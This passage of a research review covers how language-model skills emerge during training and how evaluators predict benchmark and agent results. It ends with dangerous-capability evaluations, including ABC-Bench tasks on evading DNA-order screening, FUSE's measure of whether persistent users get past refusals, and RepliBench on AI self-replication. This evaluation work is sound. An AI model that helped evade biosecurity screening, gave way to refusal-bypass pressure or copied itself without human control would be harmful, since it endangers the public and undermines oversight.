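- The composite may not depend on the part at all. A model that has seen many headlines could learn to write "RUNNING" as a familiar word without ever learning a general rule for capitals.

The threshold can also create or remove an inversion, as in this invented example.

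| Tokens (billions) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| Composite | 5% | 30% | 82% | 90% |

With a threshold of 50%, the part emerges at 100 billion tokens and the composite at 300 billion. With a threshold of 80%, the composite still emerges at 300 billion, but the part emerges at 400 billion. The full curves suggest that the model could do much of the part before it could do the composite, and that the test of the part includes some items harder than anything in the composite. An analyst who used only the 80% threshold might instead conclude that the composite doesn't need the part.

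### Knowledge tracing for checkpoints

Liu and colleagues date each skill by its first good score, so a checkpoint that scores well by chance can make the date too early. Knowledge tracing would combine the evidence from all the checkpoints. The classic version applies a learning step after every answer, because pupils learn from each exercise. A model learns from the training text between checkpoints and not from the tests, so the learning step should be applied once between each checkpoint and the next.

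Suppose a skill has three items, each with a slip of 0.10 and a guess of 0.20. The initial probability of mastery is 10%, and a model without the skill has a 15% chance of learning it between one checkpoint and the next. A model gets one item right at the first checkpoint, three at the second and two at the third. The probability of mastery is 1% after the first test, 94% after the second and 98% after the third. The third score is below 80%, but knowledge tracing treats the wrong answer as a probable slip. A rule that required three good checkpoints in a row would not yet count the skill as learned.

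Estimating the order of skills this way is harder because it takes many learners. Zhou and colleagues estimated their prerequisite network from the answers of up to a quarter of a million pupils. Nine models with 20 checkpoints each provide 180 test sessions, and sessions from the same model are closely related. Repeated training runs with different random starting points would help. Liu and colleagues mention a collection of 50 extra Pythia runs, in which van der Wal and colleagues found consistent phases of learning across runs and model sizes. The classic assumption that learners never forget might also have to be dropped, since a model's accuracy on a task can fall during training.

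### Reconstructing a learning curve from inside the model

The study's last test asks whether tasks that a model handles in similar ways internally also have similar learning curves. For each task, Liu and colleagues recorded the model's internal state just before it began to answer, and averaged it over the prompts that the model answered correctly. The result is a long list of numbers called a function vector. The similarity of two tasks depends on the distance d between their function vectors:

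K = exp(−d²/(2σ²)).

Here σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, vectors one σ apart have 0.61, and vectors three σ apart have 0.01.

They then left out one composite at a time and estimated its learning curve from the curves of the other tasks. A method called kernel ridge regression turns the similarities into a weight for each of the other tasks, and the estimated accuracy at checkpoint t is

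w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + …,

where a₁(t) is the model's accuracy on task 1 at that checkpoint. The weights stay the same throughout training. After dropping tasks whose curves were almost flat, mainly those that involve reversing a word, they had 26 composites to test.

The estimated curves had an R² between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and an average error between 7 and 20 percentage points. OLMo 2 7B's curve had an R² of 0.99 for translating French words into English in capital letters, but only 0.51 for translating English words into French in capital letters.

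When Liu and colleagues used only the simple tasks as a basis, the average error rose in every model, from a mean of about 11 points to about 24. They call this a composition bottleneck, because composites seem to have something in common that their simple parts don't capture. R² fell much less, from 0.75 to 0.69 on average, and rose in two models. The two measures differ because R² here is a squared correlation, which ignores the height of a curve. If the true accuracies at four checkpoints are 0%, 20%, 40% and 80%, an estimate of 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% has an R² of 1 and an average error of 17.5 points. The simple tasks probably give curves that have roughly the right shape but are too high, since simple tasks are easier.

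A simpler explanation for the bottleneck is that many composites closely resemble other composites. Translating French into English capitals is very similar to translating Spanish into English capitals, and the larger basis includes the similar task. Most learning curves also rise over training, so even the average of all the other curves would correlate with the missing one. The study compares only the two bases and doesn't report how well such an average would do.

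Liu and colleagues describe this as predicting a curve without testing the task during training. That is accurate, but the method needs examples that the model already answers correctly to calculate the function vector, and it uses the other tasks' accuracy at the same checkpoint. It therefore reconstructs how a known skill developed rather than forecasting when a new one will appear.

### Changing the training data

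Watching a model learn skill A before skill B can't show that A helped it learn B. Researchers can test this by training some models with extra data for A and comparing how well they learn B with how well models without the extra data do.

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) defined order entirely by such experiments in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*. They draw an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model needs no more data to learn B from an even mixture of A and B than from B alone. Only half of the mixture is examples of B, so the examples of A have to make up for the missing half. They count a skill as learned when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the right text, falls to a chosen level.

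One of their tests uses short chains of variables. A model might read that r is 1, y is the opposite of r, and b is the opposite of y. Finding r takes one step, finding that y is 0 takes two, and finding that b is 1 takes three. Each position in the chain counts as a skill. The table gives four results for small models, comparing training on a mixture with training on the target skill alone.

| Target skill | Added skills | Benefit of the mixture |
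|---|---|---|
| Third variable in a chain | First and second variables | 36% fewer training steps |
| Ones digit of a sum | Tens digit | 32% fewer training steps |
| Writing questions in Spanish | Answering questions in Spanish; writing and answering them in English | 4% lower loss after the same training |
| Identifying a text's stance | Comparing two texts | 11% lower loss after the same training |

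In the first experiment, a third of the mixture was about the third variable, the target skill, and the model needed 64% as many steps as it did when trained on that skill alone. It therefore saw about a fifth as many examples of the target skill.

The second result shows why an arrow in this graph isn't a prerequisite. Practice on the tens digit of a sum sped up learning of the ones digit, which should not need it. In 606 + 879, a person can find the ones digit from 6 + 9 alone, while the tens digit also depends on the 1 carried from 15. Perhaps the two tasks share useful internal machinery. In both the first and second experiments, the model that trained only on the target skill eventually reached the same loss, so separate practice on the added skills wasn't necessary. The model may still have learned the earlier steps of the chain along the way, since it can hardly find b without them.

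Finding the arrows exactly requires a training run for each skill and each pair of skills. One experiment has 23 kinds of task, so it would take 276 runs. Chen and colleagues also use an approximation that takes less compute, in which they train briefly on each skill and check which other skills improve.

The arrows depend heavily on how researchers divide the data into skills. Grouping one dataset by type of instruction produced 97% of the possible arrows, so nearly every skill seemed to help every other, while grouping a collection of legal texts by source produced only 4%. Text similarity was also a poor guide to skills. When Chen and colleagues clustered the variable-chain examples by their embeddings, they put at most 39% in the right group. Clustering them by how the loss changed over ten training runs raised this to 61%. The same problem could affect the method of Liu, Xu and Gu, which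 starts its Q-matrix from embeddings, although their method can correct the matrix using the models' answers.

Skill-it itself is a procedure that uses the arrows to choose training data. At each stage it multiplies the share of skill i by

exp(η × (A_i1 L₁ + A_i2 L₂ + …)),

and rescales the shares to add up to 1. A_ij is the strength of the arrow from skill i to skill j, L_j is the current loss on skill j, and η controls the size of the adjustment. A skill gets more data if it helps with skills that the model hasn't yet learned. On the variable chains, this gave about 36 points higher accuracy than random sampling. A language model with 3 billion parameters did better on a set of standard tests after a billion extra tokens chosen with the arrows than after 3 billion drawn evenly from all the sources. Arrows that mean only "this helps" can therefore still be valuable to a developer who is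 choosing data.

Earlier training can speed up a skill without teaching any recognisable part of it. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a small model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, then on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. They tested it on the 17 tasks from the implicit curriculum suite on which at least one version of the model reached 80%. The version with logic training reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a version without it, and finished at 87.4%, against 77.3%. The tasks include forming plurals, which does not require formal logic. The estimate of 36 billion tokens is uncertain because each version had only one full training run. The version without logic training must also have reached 80% and then slipped back, since it finished below that level.

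### A controlled test of prerequisites

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, ran a more controlled test as part of a larger project to map the internal organisation of language models. They sorted abilities into four levels (perception, representation, abstraction and application) and asked whether training on a lower level helps with a higher one. Their higher-level task was two-hop reasoning, which joins two facts. For example, a model might have to name the city where Anna's teacher lives by combining a fact that names the teacher with another that gives the teacher's city. The lower-level task would be to retrieve either fact alone.

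In the test's three settings, the facts are in the prompt, in what the model learned from training, or partly in each. Sun and colleagues used Pythia models of several sizes, synthetic benchmarks with about 2 million examples each, and five random starting points per condition. Adding lower-level examples also gives a model more data, which could help by itself. To rule this out, they compared models trained with lower-level examples to models that received two or three times as many two-hop examples and no lower-level ones.

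Training on lower-level tasks improved two-hop reasoning in all three settings. When the model needed both kinds of fact, training on both lower-level tasks worked best. The differences were very reliable, with t statistics from 5.9 to 42.8. But a t statistic compares a difference with the variation between runs, so even a small improvement can have a large t statistic.

This design gives better evidence for a particular arrow than an emergence order does, because only the training data differ between conditions. It supports the claim that lower-level practice helps, but not that two-hop reasoning is impossible without it. Sun and colleagues call the relation an operational prerequisite, which is weaker than strict necessity. The comparison models received more of the same two-hop task, so variety in the training data might also explain part of the gain. A version with an equal amount of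 unrelated data would test this, and the formal logic result suggests the test would be worthwhile.

### Why skills might appear in an order

An order can arise even if no skill depends on another. Liu and colleagues build partly on the quanta theory of Michaud and colleagues, in which a model's knowledge consists of many separate units that it either has or lacks. The model first learns the units that reduce its loss most. A unit that helps with one token in a hundred will usually come before one that helps with one in ten thousand, even if neither depends on the other. Individual skills appear suddenly, but there are so many units that the total loss falls smoothly. Models that train on similar text would then learn skills in similar orders, so the average correlation of 0.81 fits this theory and a theory of prerequisites equally well.

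Neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. For example, language models learn which word tends to follow the previous word before they learn patterns that span several words. This tendency would lead models to learn many component skills before the skills that combine them, even if the components weren't prerequisites. It doesn't give a precise prediction because, as Liu and colleagues point out, researchers often leave "simple" undefined, and they can't use a measure of how simple a function is to rank tasks by difficulty.

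Other theories assume that learning one thing can depend on having learned another. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, distinguish concepts, which a model learns from text, from skills, which it builds out of concepts and simpler skills. In their theory, a model learns a concept when it meets a text in which that concept is the only one it doesn't know. If one text involves only concept A, a second involves A and B, and a third involves B and C, the model learns A from the first, then B from the second, then C from the third. Without the first text, it learns none of them. If the texts instead involve only C, then C and B, then B and A, it learns the same concepts in the opposite order. The order in which a model learns concepts can therefore depend on the training text rather than on the concepts themselves.

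In Nayak and Varshney's theory, a model acquires a skill at one level only when it has all the required skills from the level below and at least one concept linked to the new skill. This can make an advanced skill appear abruptly. Suppose a skill requires four others, and the model has each of them independently with probability p. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance that the model has all four rises from 6% to 66%. Nayak and Varshney assume these requirements, so their theory can explain what prerequisites would do, but it provides no evidence that any particular real skill requires another.

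In Arora and Goyal's theory, by contrast, a falling loss means that a model is improving at individual skills and at combinations of them simultaneously, as Liu and colleagues summarise it. A composite skill could then improve alongside its parts and emerge later only because two steps offer more chances for error. The full learning curves would help to decide between these theories. A composite's accuracy should stay close to the product of its parts' accuracies throughout training if the composite only combines those parts, but should lag behind that product and then catch up if combining is a skill of its own.

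### From small models to frontier systems

Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could use the paper's tasks to check whether a model is developing skills ahead of or behind schedule. A shared order of skills would help, but a schedule also needs times, which varied between models. A developer could say that translation should come after plurals without knowing how many training tokens either should take.

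Today's leading systems are also much larger than the models in these experiments, and tasks such as forming plurals are trivial for them. The implicit curriculum study covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers of frontier systems then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks such as mathematics and programming. If the reward depends only on the final result, a model may learn to solve a task using different component skills from the ones its developers expected. Developers may also choose tasks that strengthen an advanced skill directly, which could change the order of skills that pretraining produced.

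Written reasoning could also change the order. The small models had to answer immediately, and most of them never learned to write "children" backwards as "nerdlihc". This is hard to do without intermediate steps because language models read words in pieces rather than letter by letter. A model that can write out the letters first may do it easily, and might then pass the composite as soon as it can form the plural. To find out whether the order holds for frontier systems, a developer would have to run the tests on its own reinforcement-learning checkpoints, both with and without written reasoning.

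## Predicting results on tasks that have not been run

An evaluator with a large response matrix would like to predict how the same models will do on tasks they haven't attempted, and how next year's models will do. Prediction is also a strict test of skill profiles, because a profile of 28 skills can fit old answers by matching chance patterns that won't help it predict new ones.

### Four tests of prediction

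Suppose an evaluator has the answers of 100 models to 1,000 maths questions. She could try to predict four kinds of result.

| Test | Result to predict | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cells | One model's answer to a question that other models have answered | The model's other answers, and the other models' answers to that question |
| New items | Answers to a new question of the same kind | The question's text, and answers to similar questions |
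| New benchmarks | Answers to a different set of questions, such as physics problems | The questions' text, and answers to less similar questions |
| Stronger models | Results of a model more capable than all 100 | Weaker models' answers, and perhaps the new model's results on other tests |

Missing cells in a table of models and questions are the easiest results to predict, because other models' answers already show how hard each question is. On a leaderboard, a near-copy of the model has often answered the same question too.

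Nobody has answered a new item, so the evaluator has to estimate its difficulty without response data, usually from the item's text. If she assumes a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, she will predict that a model at θ = 1 passes 73% of the time. If the difficulty is really 3, the model will pass only 12% of the time.

Even a good rule for estimating difficulty may fail on a new benchmark. For example, longer questions might be harder in a set of word problems but easier in a set of puzzles, where the extra text contains hints. A stronger model may also have skills that none of the 100 models had, and the answers in the matrix don't show which tasks those skills would let it solve.

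A researcher might therefore correctly predict a stronger model's score on a benchmark that weaker models have already taken, yet have no way to predict its score on a benchmark that no model has taken. Early warning of a hazardous ability could require both kinds of prediction.

### What AUC measures

Most studies of new items report AUC, which measures how often a method ranks right answers above wrong ones. Suppose a method predicts that a model has a 90%, 70%, 60% and 30% chance of answering four questions correctly, and the model gets the first and third right. Of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the method misorders only the pair with 60% and 70%, so its AUC is 0.75. Random guesses have an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a method that gives every question the same probability also gets 0.5.

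AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving all four probabilities would leave it at 0.75 but lower the predicted score on the whole test from 63% to 31%. A method with a good AUC can therefore badly mispredict a model's overall score.

Researchers can calculate AUC for one model across many questions or for one question across many models. A general ability score can be very useful for ranking models on one question, but it can't rank questions for one model because the model's score is the same for every question.

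### New questions and new benchmarks

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) ranked questions for each of 41 models. They listed 35 mathematical abilities, including knowledge of algebra and multi-step problem solving. A language model then labelled each question in three maths benchmarks with the abilities it required, and experts checked a tenth of the labels. Zhang and colleagues used these labels, which form a Q-matrix, and a neural version of multidimensional IRT to estimate each model's abilities.

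To predict answers to new questions, they gave every question the same default difficulty and discrimination. The predictions for one model could therefore differ only because the Q-matrix listed different abilities. In one test they fitted the method to 90% of a benchmark's questions and predicted the rest, and in another they predicted a different benchmark. The mean AUC was above 0.81 within benchmarks and between 0.77 and 0.81 across them. (The abstract gives wider ranges, 0.80–0.89 and 0.77–0.86.)

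The simplest baselines, a model's overall accuracy and IRT with one ability, both had an AUC of 0.500 because each gave every new question the same probability. The comparison shows that the labels contain information about which questions are hard, but it can't show that 35 abilities predict better than one.

A stronger baseline would predict each model's answers from the average ability profile of all 41 models. If it did as well as using the model's own profile, the method would have learned only that some kinds of question are harder than others. None of the paper's three baselines tests this.

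Surprisingly, a required ability above 0.5 on its scale can only raise the method's predicted chance of success. If a model is above 0.5 on every ability, adding another requirement to a question can't make it look harder. This differs from DINA, where an extra requirement can never make a question look easier.

Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, estimated question properties directly from the text. They turned each question into an embedding e, and a neural network φ (phi) converted it into a short list of latent properties. In their method, the probability that model i passes question j is

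P = σ(α_i + u_i1 φ₁(e_j) + u_i2 φ₂(e_j) + …),

where α_i is the model's baseline success and the u's are its strengths on the latent properties. The data came from 11 sets of questions, or scenarios, on subjects as different as mathematics and facts from Wikipedia.

Within a scenario, the method ranked models on new questions better than their average accuracy did, and better than a text-based version with one difficulty per question. Its advantage over a plain logistic regression on the embeddings varied by scenario. Across scenarios, the method still ranked models to some extent, but its AUC for ranking questions was often close to 0.5. General ability seems to carry over to new subjects better than a rule about which texts are hard. The benchmarks in *Beyond Scores* all test maths and share one list of abilities, which may explain why its AUC fell so little.

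Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of the AUC values, which makes any method look better than it typically is. For a question that ten models pass and ten fail, even random predictions have an AUC above 0.67 about one time in ten. The comparisons between methods are more informative than the AUC values themselves.

### Rating how much a question demands

ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels") defines 18 abilities in advance, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. Annotators use written rules to rate how much of each ability a question needs. The ADeLe Team then measures how each model's success rate changes with these ratings, which gives an ability profile for the model. To predict the model's result on a new question, the team compares this profile with the question's ratings.

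Suppose a model usually succeeds up to level 5 in reasoning but only up to level 2 in knowledge. It should do well on a question that demands level 4 in reasoning and level 1 in knowledge, and badly if the demands are reversed. The demand levels include an estimate of difficulty, which a yes-or-no Q-matrix mostly lacks.

Across 15 models, ADeLe's predictions had an average AUC of 0.82 (range 0.78 to 0.88) on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 (range 0.73 to 0.85) on questions from unfamiliar tasks. The simplest baseline, which assigns every question the same probability, would score 0.5. A fairer comparison would be a baseline that uses a single rating of each question's overall difficulty. The ADeLe team argues that one dimension predicts much less well than many, but its overview gives no figure for this.

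ADeLe's scales don't depend on which other models the evaluator has tested, unlike those of IRT and the Epoch Capabilities Index. A profile can include an ability that every model has, which factor analysis would miss. But building a profile requires the model's answers, so these results don't show that ADeLe can predict how a model that doesn't exist yet will perform.

The ratings also suggest that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it requires. The team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with those they actually measure, and gave nine of the benchmarks a validity of 0%.

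### Observational scaling laws

Traditional scaling laws predict a model's performance from the amount of computation (compute) that its developer used to train it. They work best within one model family, because some developers get much more out of the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced compute with scores on standard benchmarks. Their method has four steps:

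1. Collect the scores of many models on standard benchmarks. The main analysis used 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks.
2. Use principal component analysis to summarise each model's scores as three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃. These captured about 97% of the variance, and S₁ alone captured nearly 80%. Ruan and colleagues interpreted them as general, reasoning and programming ability.
3. Fit a logistic curve to weaker models' results on the target task: accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α).
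4. Calculate the three numbers for a stronger model from its standard benchmark scores, and use the curve to predict its result on the target task.

Suppose the fitted values are β₁ = 1.5, β₂ = 0, β₃ = 0.8 and α = −3. A weak model with S₁ = 1 and S₃ = 0 should score 18% on the target task. A stronger model with S₁ = 3 and S₃ = 1 should score 91%. A model with the same general ability but weak programming skill, with S₁ = 3 and S₃ = −1, should score 67%.

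Ruan and colleagues applied this method to agent tests, in which a model has to take many actions to complete a task. They fitted the curves to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and predicted the results of the best tenth of models. The predictions were close and relied heavily on programming scores. But the best tenth was GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other, so only three results were predicted.

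The predictions for GPT-4 also used GPT-4's own scores on the standard benchmarks. An evaluator who already had GPT-4 could have used the method to estimate its agent results before running the agent tests. To forecast those results from GPT-3.5 alone, the evaluator would also have had to forecast GPT-4's benchmark scores.

A later check provides better evidence because it tested curves that were already published and couldn't be adjusted to fit the new results. Ruan and colleagues published the fitted curves in May 2024, including four for tasks on which earlier researchers had seen sudden jumps in performance, such as unscrambling words. In September they compared the curves' predictions with the results of 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and found that the predictions were still accurate.

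### Separating size from skill

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the first component in such an analysis is largely a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on almost everything, so size can dominate the estimates of skill. Ordinary factor analysis has the same problem. Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. In simplified form,

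capability_k = γ_k × log(size) + u_k
score_j = λ_j1 × capability₁ + λ_j2 × capability₂ + … + e_j.

Here γ_k (gamma) measures how strongly a capability depends on size, u_k is the part of the capability that size doesn't explain, and e_j is measurement error. Suppose a model with ten times as many parameters usually scores 20 points higher on a reasoning test. If a model with 7 billion parameters scores 55 and one with 70 billion scores 60, the smaller model does 15 points better relative to the larger one than their sizes suggest.

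Kearns fitted the model to Open LLM Leaderboard results on the varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. It did better than ordinary factor analysis on measures of fit that penalise extra complexity, and the dominant factor that had tracked the size of the AI models disappeared. The model also predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than observational scaling laws.

Kearns describes the held-out tasks as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data used in the fit. They test prediction on new benchmarks but not for models stronger than those in the fit, and the test is weak if they come from the same collection as the fitted tasks. A factor that rises with model size may also be a real ability, since larger models may reason better. Outsiders would struggle to apply the method to the leading models because developers often keep model sizes secret.

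### Forecasts for January 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of forecasting the best score that models that didn't exist yet would get on a benchmark. Two predict the score directly from release date or training compute. The other four first predict a general score, then use a logistic curve to convert it into a benchmark score. The general score is either the first principal component or a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

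Pimpale and colleagues tested these methods on 38 models, fitting the methods to earlier releases and predicting the results of later ones. The table shows the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| General score used | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

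Forecasts based on release dates were more accurate when they used a general score. The errors were about 8 to 10 percentage points, but some test periods lasted only two months, so these errors provide little evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on release dates and Elo ratings, which are public for most leading models. They forecast performance on three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, Cybench has 40 cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research tasks, on which a score of 1 matches human experts. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they made one forecast for a simple agent and another for the best publicly known agents. Better elicitation made a large difference on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple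 agent and 62% with the best public one.

The results for the best agents and for RE-Bench come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which also gives the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people. The result for a simple agent comes from a February 2026 ranking that Willison reported on his blog.

| Benchmark | Best score around the end of 2024 | Forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for the end of 2025 | Result |
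|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple agent | – | 54% | – | 76.8% |
| Cybench, best agents | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The simplest baseline is to assume that scores will not change. The forecasts beat it on all three benchmarks where Epoch AI gives a starting score, but only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. On RE-Bench, the survey's median was almost exactly right and the statistical forecast was much too low. The RE-Bench result is for Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

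The forecast for a simple agent was 23 points too low. Better tools can't easily explain the error, because SWE-bench describes the later agent as a simple loop with only a command line, whereas the agent in the forecasting study also had a Python shell and a file editor. The models had changed, though, and the top result came from Claude Opus 4.5 with a high reasoning setting.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Scores did reach 90% within this interval, since the best was 80.9% at the end of 2025 and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists one of 97% in September 2026. But the 97% came from a simple agent, and the forecast date for simple agents to reach 90% was January 2028.

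For Cybench, they expected the best agents to reach 90% around December 2026, with an interval beginning in April. The summary page *Cybench* lists Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 100% on the 35 challenges that Anthropic runs. Even if it failed the other five, it would score 87.5% on all 40, so the best agents probably reached 90% before the interval began.

### Why forecasts fail

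Pimpale and colleagues calculated their intervals by refitting the curves to random resamples of the same models. The intervals therefore reflect the uncertainty from having few models, but not the possible effect of a training method that hardly any of those models used. Reasoning models were new at the time, and the researchers warned that such models could speed up progress beyond the forecasts. Progress on Cybench and RE-Bench did turn out to be faster than forecast.

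Forecasts can also be too high. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the *AI 2027* scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. In 2025, scores on the benchmark rose more slowly than several forecasters expected, but they then rose from 80.9% to 97% in about eight months.

Sudden rises are hard to forecast because curves that look almost the same at low scores can diverge at higher ones. Suppose weak models at S = 0 and S = 1 score 2% and 5% on a new task. A logistic curve through these points predicts 70% at S = 5. Changing the second score to 3% would lower the prediction to 14%, and changing it to 7% would raise it to 93%. On a test of 100 questions, luck could easily move the score by two points. Ruan and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting dozens of models at once, which forecasters can't do when only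 a few models perform above chance.

Changing the tools can change how models rank as well as their scores. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives two sets of results for three versions of GPT-5.4 on a harder programming benchmark, one from a bare command line and one from Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

| Model | Command line | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
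| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The smallest version, nano, gained almost 15 points from Codex and overtook mini. A forecaster who estimated each model's command-line ability and assumed Codex would help them all equally would have made large errors.

Saturated tests cause a different problem. By September 2026, the three highest scores on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's ranking were 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. The test has 500 problems, so first and third place differ by only four. Scores this close hardly distinguish the models and are of little use for predicting results on harder tasks. Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% of the problems contain errors. If that is right, a score of 97% may partly reflect answers that models memorised or learned to guess.

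### Whether prerequisites improve prediction

None of these studies shows that knowing prerequisites improves prediction over a general ability score. There is some evidence that scores for several abilities predict better than a single score. Ruan and colleagues got their best results in most experiments with three components, and Shang and colleagues' method did better than a version with a single difficulty scale. But neither method uses which skills depend on which. The Q-matrix in *Beyond Scores* lists the abilities each question requires but not which abilities depend on others, and the paper's baseline comparisons don't show how much the list improves prediction. In the study of learning curves during training, a composite task's curve was harder to reconstruct from the simple parts of composite tasks alone than from a set that also included other composites.

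The comparison of AI models with New York's maths standards suggests that school prerequisites may do little to improve forecasts for strong models. Passing a question was almost no evidence that these models had passed its prerequisites, so passing a prerequisite should be almost no evidence that they will pass the later question. Prerequisites that researchers confirmed by training experiments might be more useful, but nobody seems to have tried using them in a forecast.

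A direct test of whether knowing a task's prerequisites helps predict results on it would compare three predictions of scores on the same advanced task, for models stronger than any used to fit the predictors. The first would use only general ability, the second would add scores on the supposed prerequisites, and the third would instead add scores on unrelated tasks of equal difficulty. Knowing the prerequisites would help only if the second prediction were more accurate than both of the others. If the unrelated tasks helped just as much, the gain would probably come from measuring general ability more precisely.

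## Predicting hazardous abilities before testing them

Developers and governments can't wait for that comparison, because they already have to judge whether new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They can't test some of these abilities directly, because that would mean having a model help make a real weapon and seeing whether it works. Evaluators therefore infer that a hazardous ability is probably near if a model's general score is high, and that a model probably lacks the ability if it lacks a skill the ability requires.

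### The case for each inference and for direct tests

Developers already have a model's general scores, and getting them involves no dangerous material. These scores also give some warning of hazards for which nobody has written a test. The best argument for relying on them is that hazardous work mostly uses ordinary skills. Finding a security flaw takes much the same understanding of code as fixing a bug, so a model that has become much better at programming has probably become better at hacking. However, developers can't tell from a general score alone how high it must be before a model can do hazardous work. The score also misleads if the developer has deliberately removed some kinds of knowledge.

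Evaluators can rule out a hazardous ability by showing that a model lacks one of its prerequisites. If an attack has ten necessary parts and a model can't do one of them, its skill at the other nine doesn't matter. Evaluators can choose a part that is harmless to test, and a developer can cite the model's failure as a reason to release it. But this reasoning works only if every route to the harm requires that part and the test would have detected the skill if the model had it.

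In principle, direct tests cover both the work of combining the parts and any part the experts forgot to list. But they tend to give late warning, because a model can't pass until it already has the ability. They are also direct only to a degree. The most realistic biological test so far used a harmless virus, and the most realistic cyber tests used simulated networks with no defenders.

### Stages chosen by experts

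The prerequisites in current tests come from experts' descriptions of how someone might cause harm, not from patterns in models' answers. The experts divide the harmful activity into broad stages and write questions or tasks for each stage.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, divide a cyberattack into four stages, which are gathering information about the target, finding a weakness and preparing to use it, breaking in, and what the attacker does afterwards. For biological weapons they describe an initial idea followed by a repeated cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. Academics and consultants then wrote roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.)

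*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on three practical tasks, each a step toward obtaining a dangerous DNA sequence: designing DNA fragments, getting an order past the suppliers' safety screening, and programming a laboratory robot to join the fragments. Liu and colleagues think such tests are especially informative when together they cover a whole "risk chain", and they acknowledge that these three leave some steps out.

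The table gives average scores, including partial credit, for three models that rarely or never refused, and for biologists with programming experience.

| Test taker | Designing fragments | Passing screening | Programming the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

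All three models do better on the last step than on the middle one. The stages are in the order someone would carry them out, which may not be the order of difficulty or the order in which a model learns the skills. A model can program the robot without being able to get an order past screening. The experts claim that the whole activity needs every stage, which is the "and" rule of the DINA model.

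Some stages measure refusal rather than skill. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows a path from what a model knows, to whether a persistent user can get past its refusals, to how useful its answers are once it complies. It uses item response theory for the first stage and a language model's scores for the other two. A model that keeps refusing at the second stage may still have every skill that the harm requires. Refusals cause the same problem in ABC-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every version of the screening task and so have no score on it. An evaluator who counted those refusals as failures would conclude that two of the strongest models lacked a prerequisite that weaker models had.

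In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the experts start from the outcomes they want to prevent, including an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network and the automated discovery and use of unknown flaws in popular software. Meta then tests "enabling capabilities" for these outcomes, such as writing code that exploits a known type of flaw. In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a benchmark for another hazard, AI systems that copy themselves without human help. It is meant to detect such abilities while they are still emerging.

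### What WMDP measures

WMDP measures knowledge close to dangerous knowledge. Publishing a list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about topics that come before the dangerous ones, resemble them or form part of them, and removed sensitive information. They argue that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that doesn't know this material probably can't help much with a weapon, but one that does may still be unable to put the knowledge together in the right sequence of steps.

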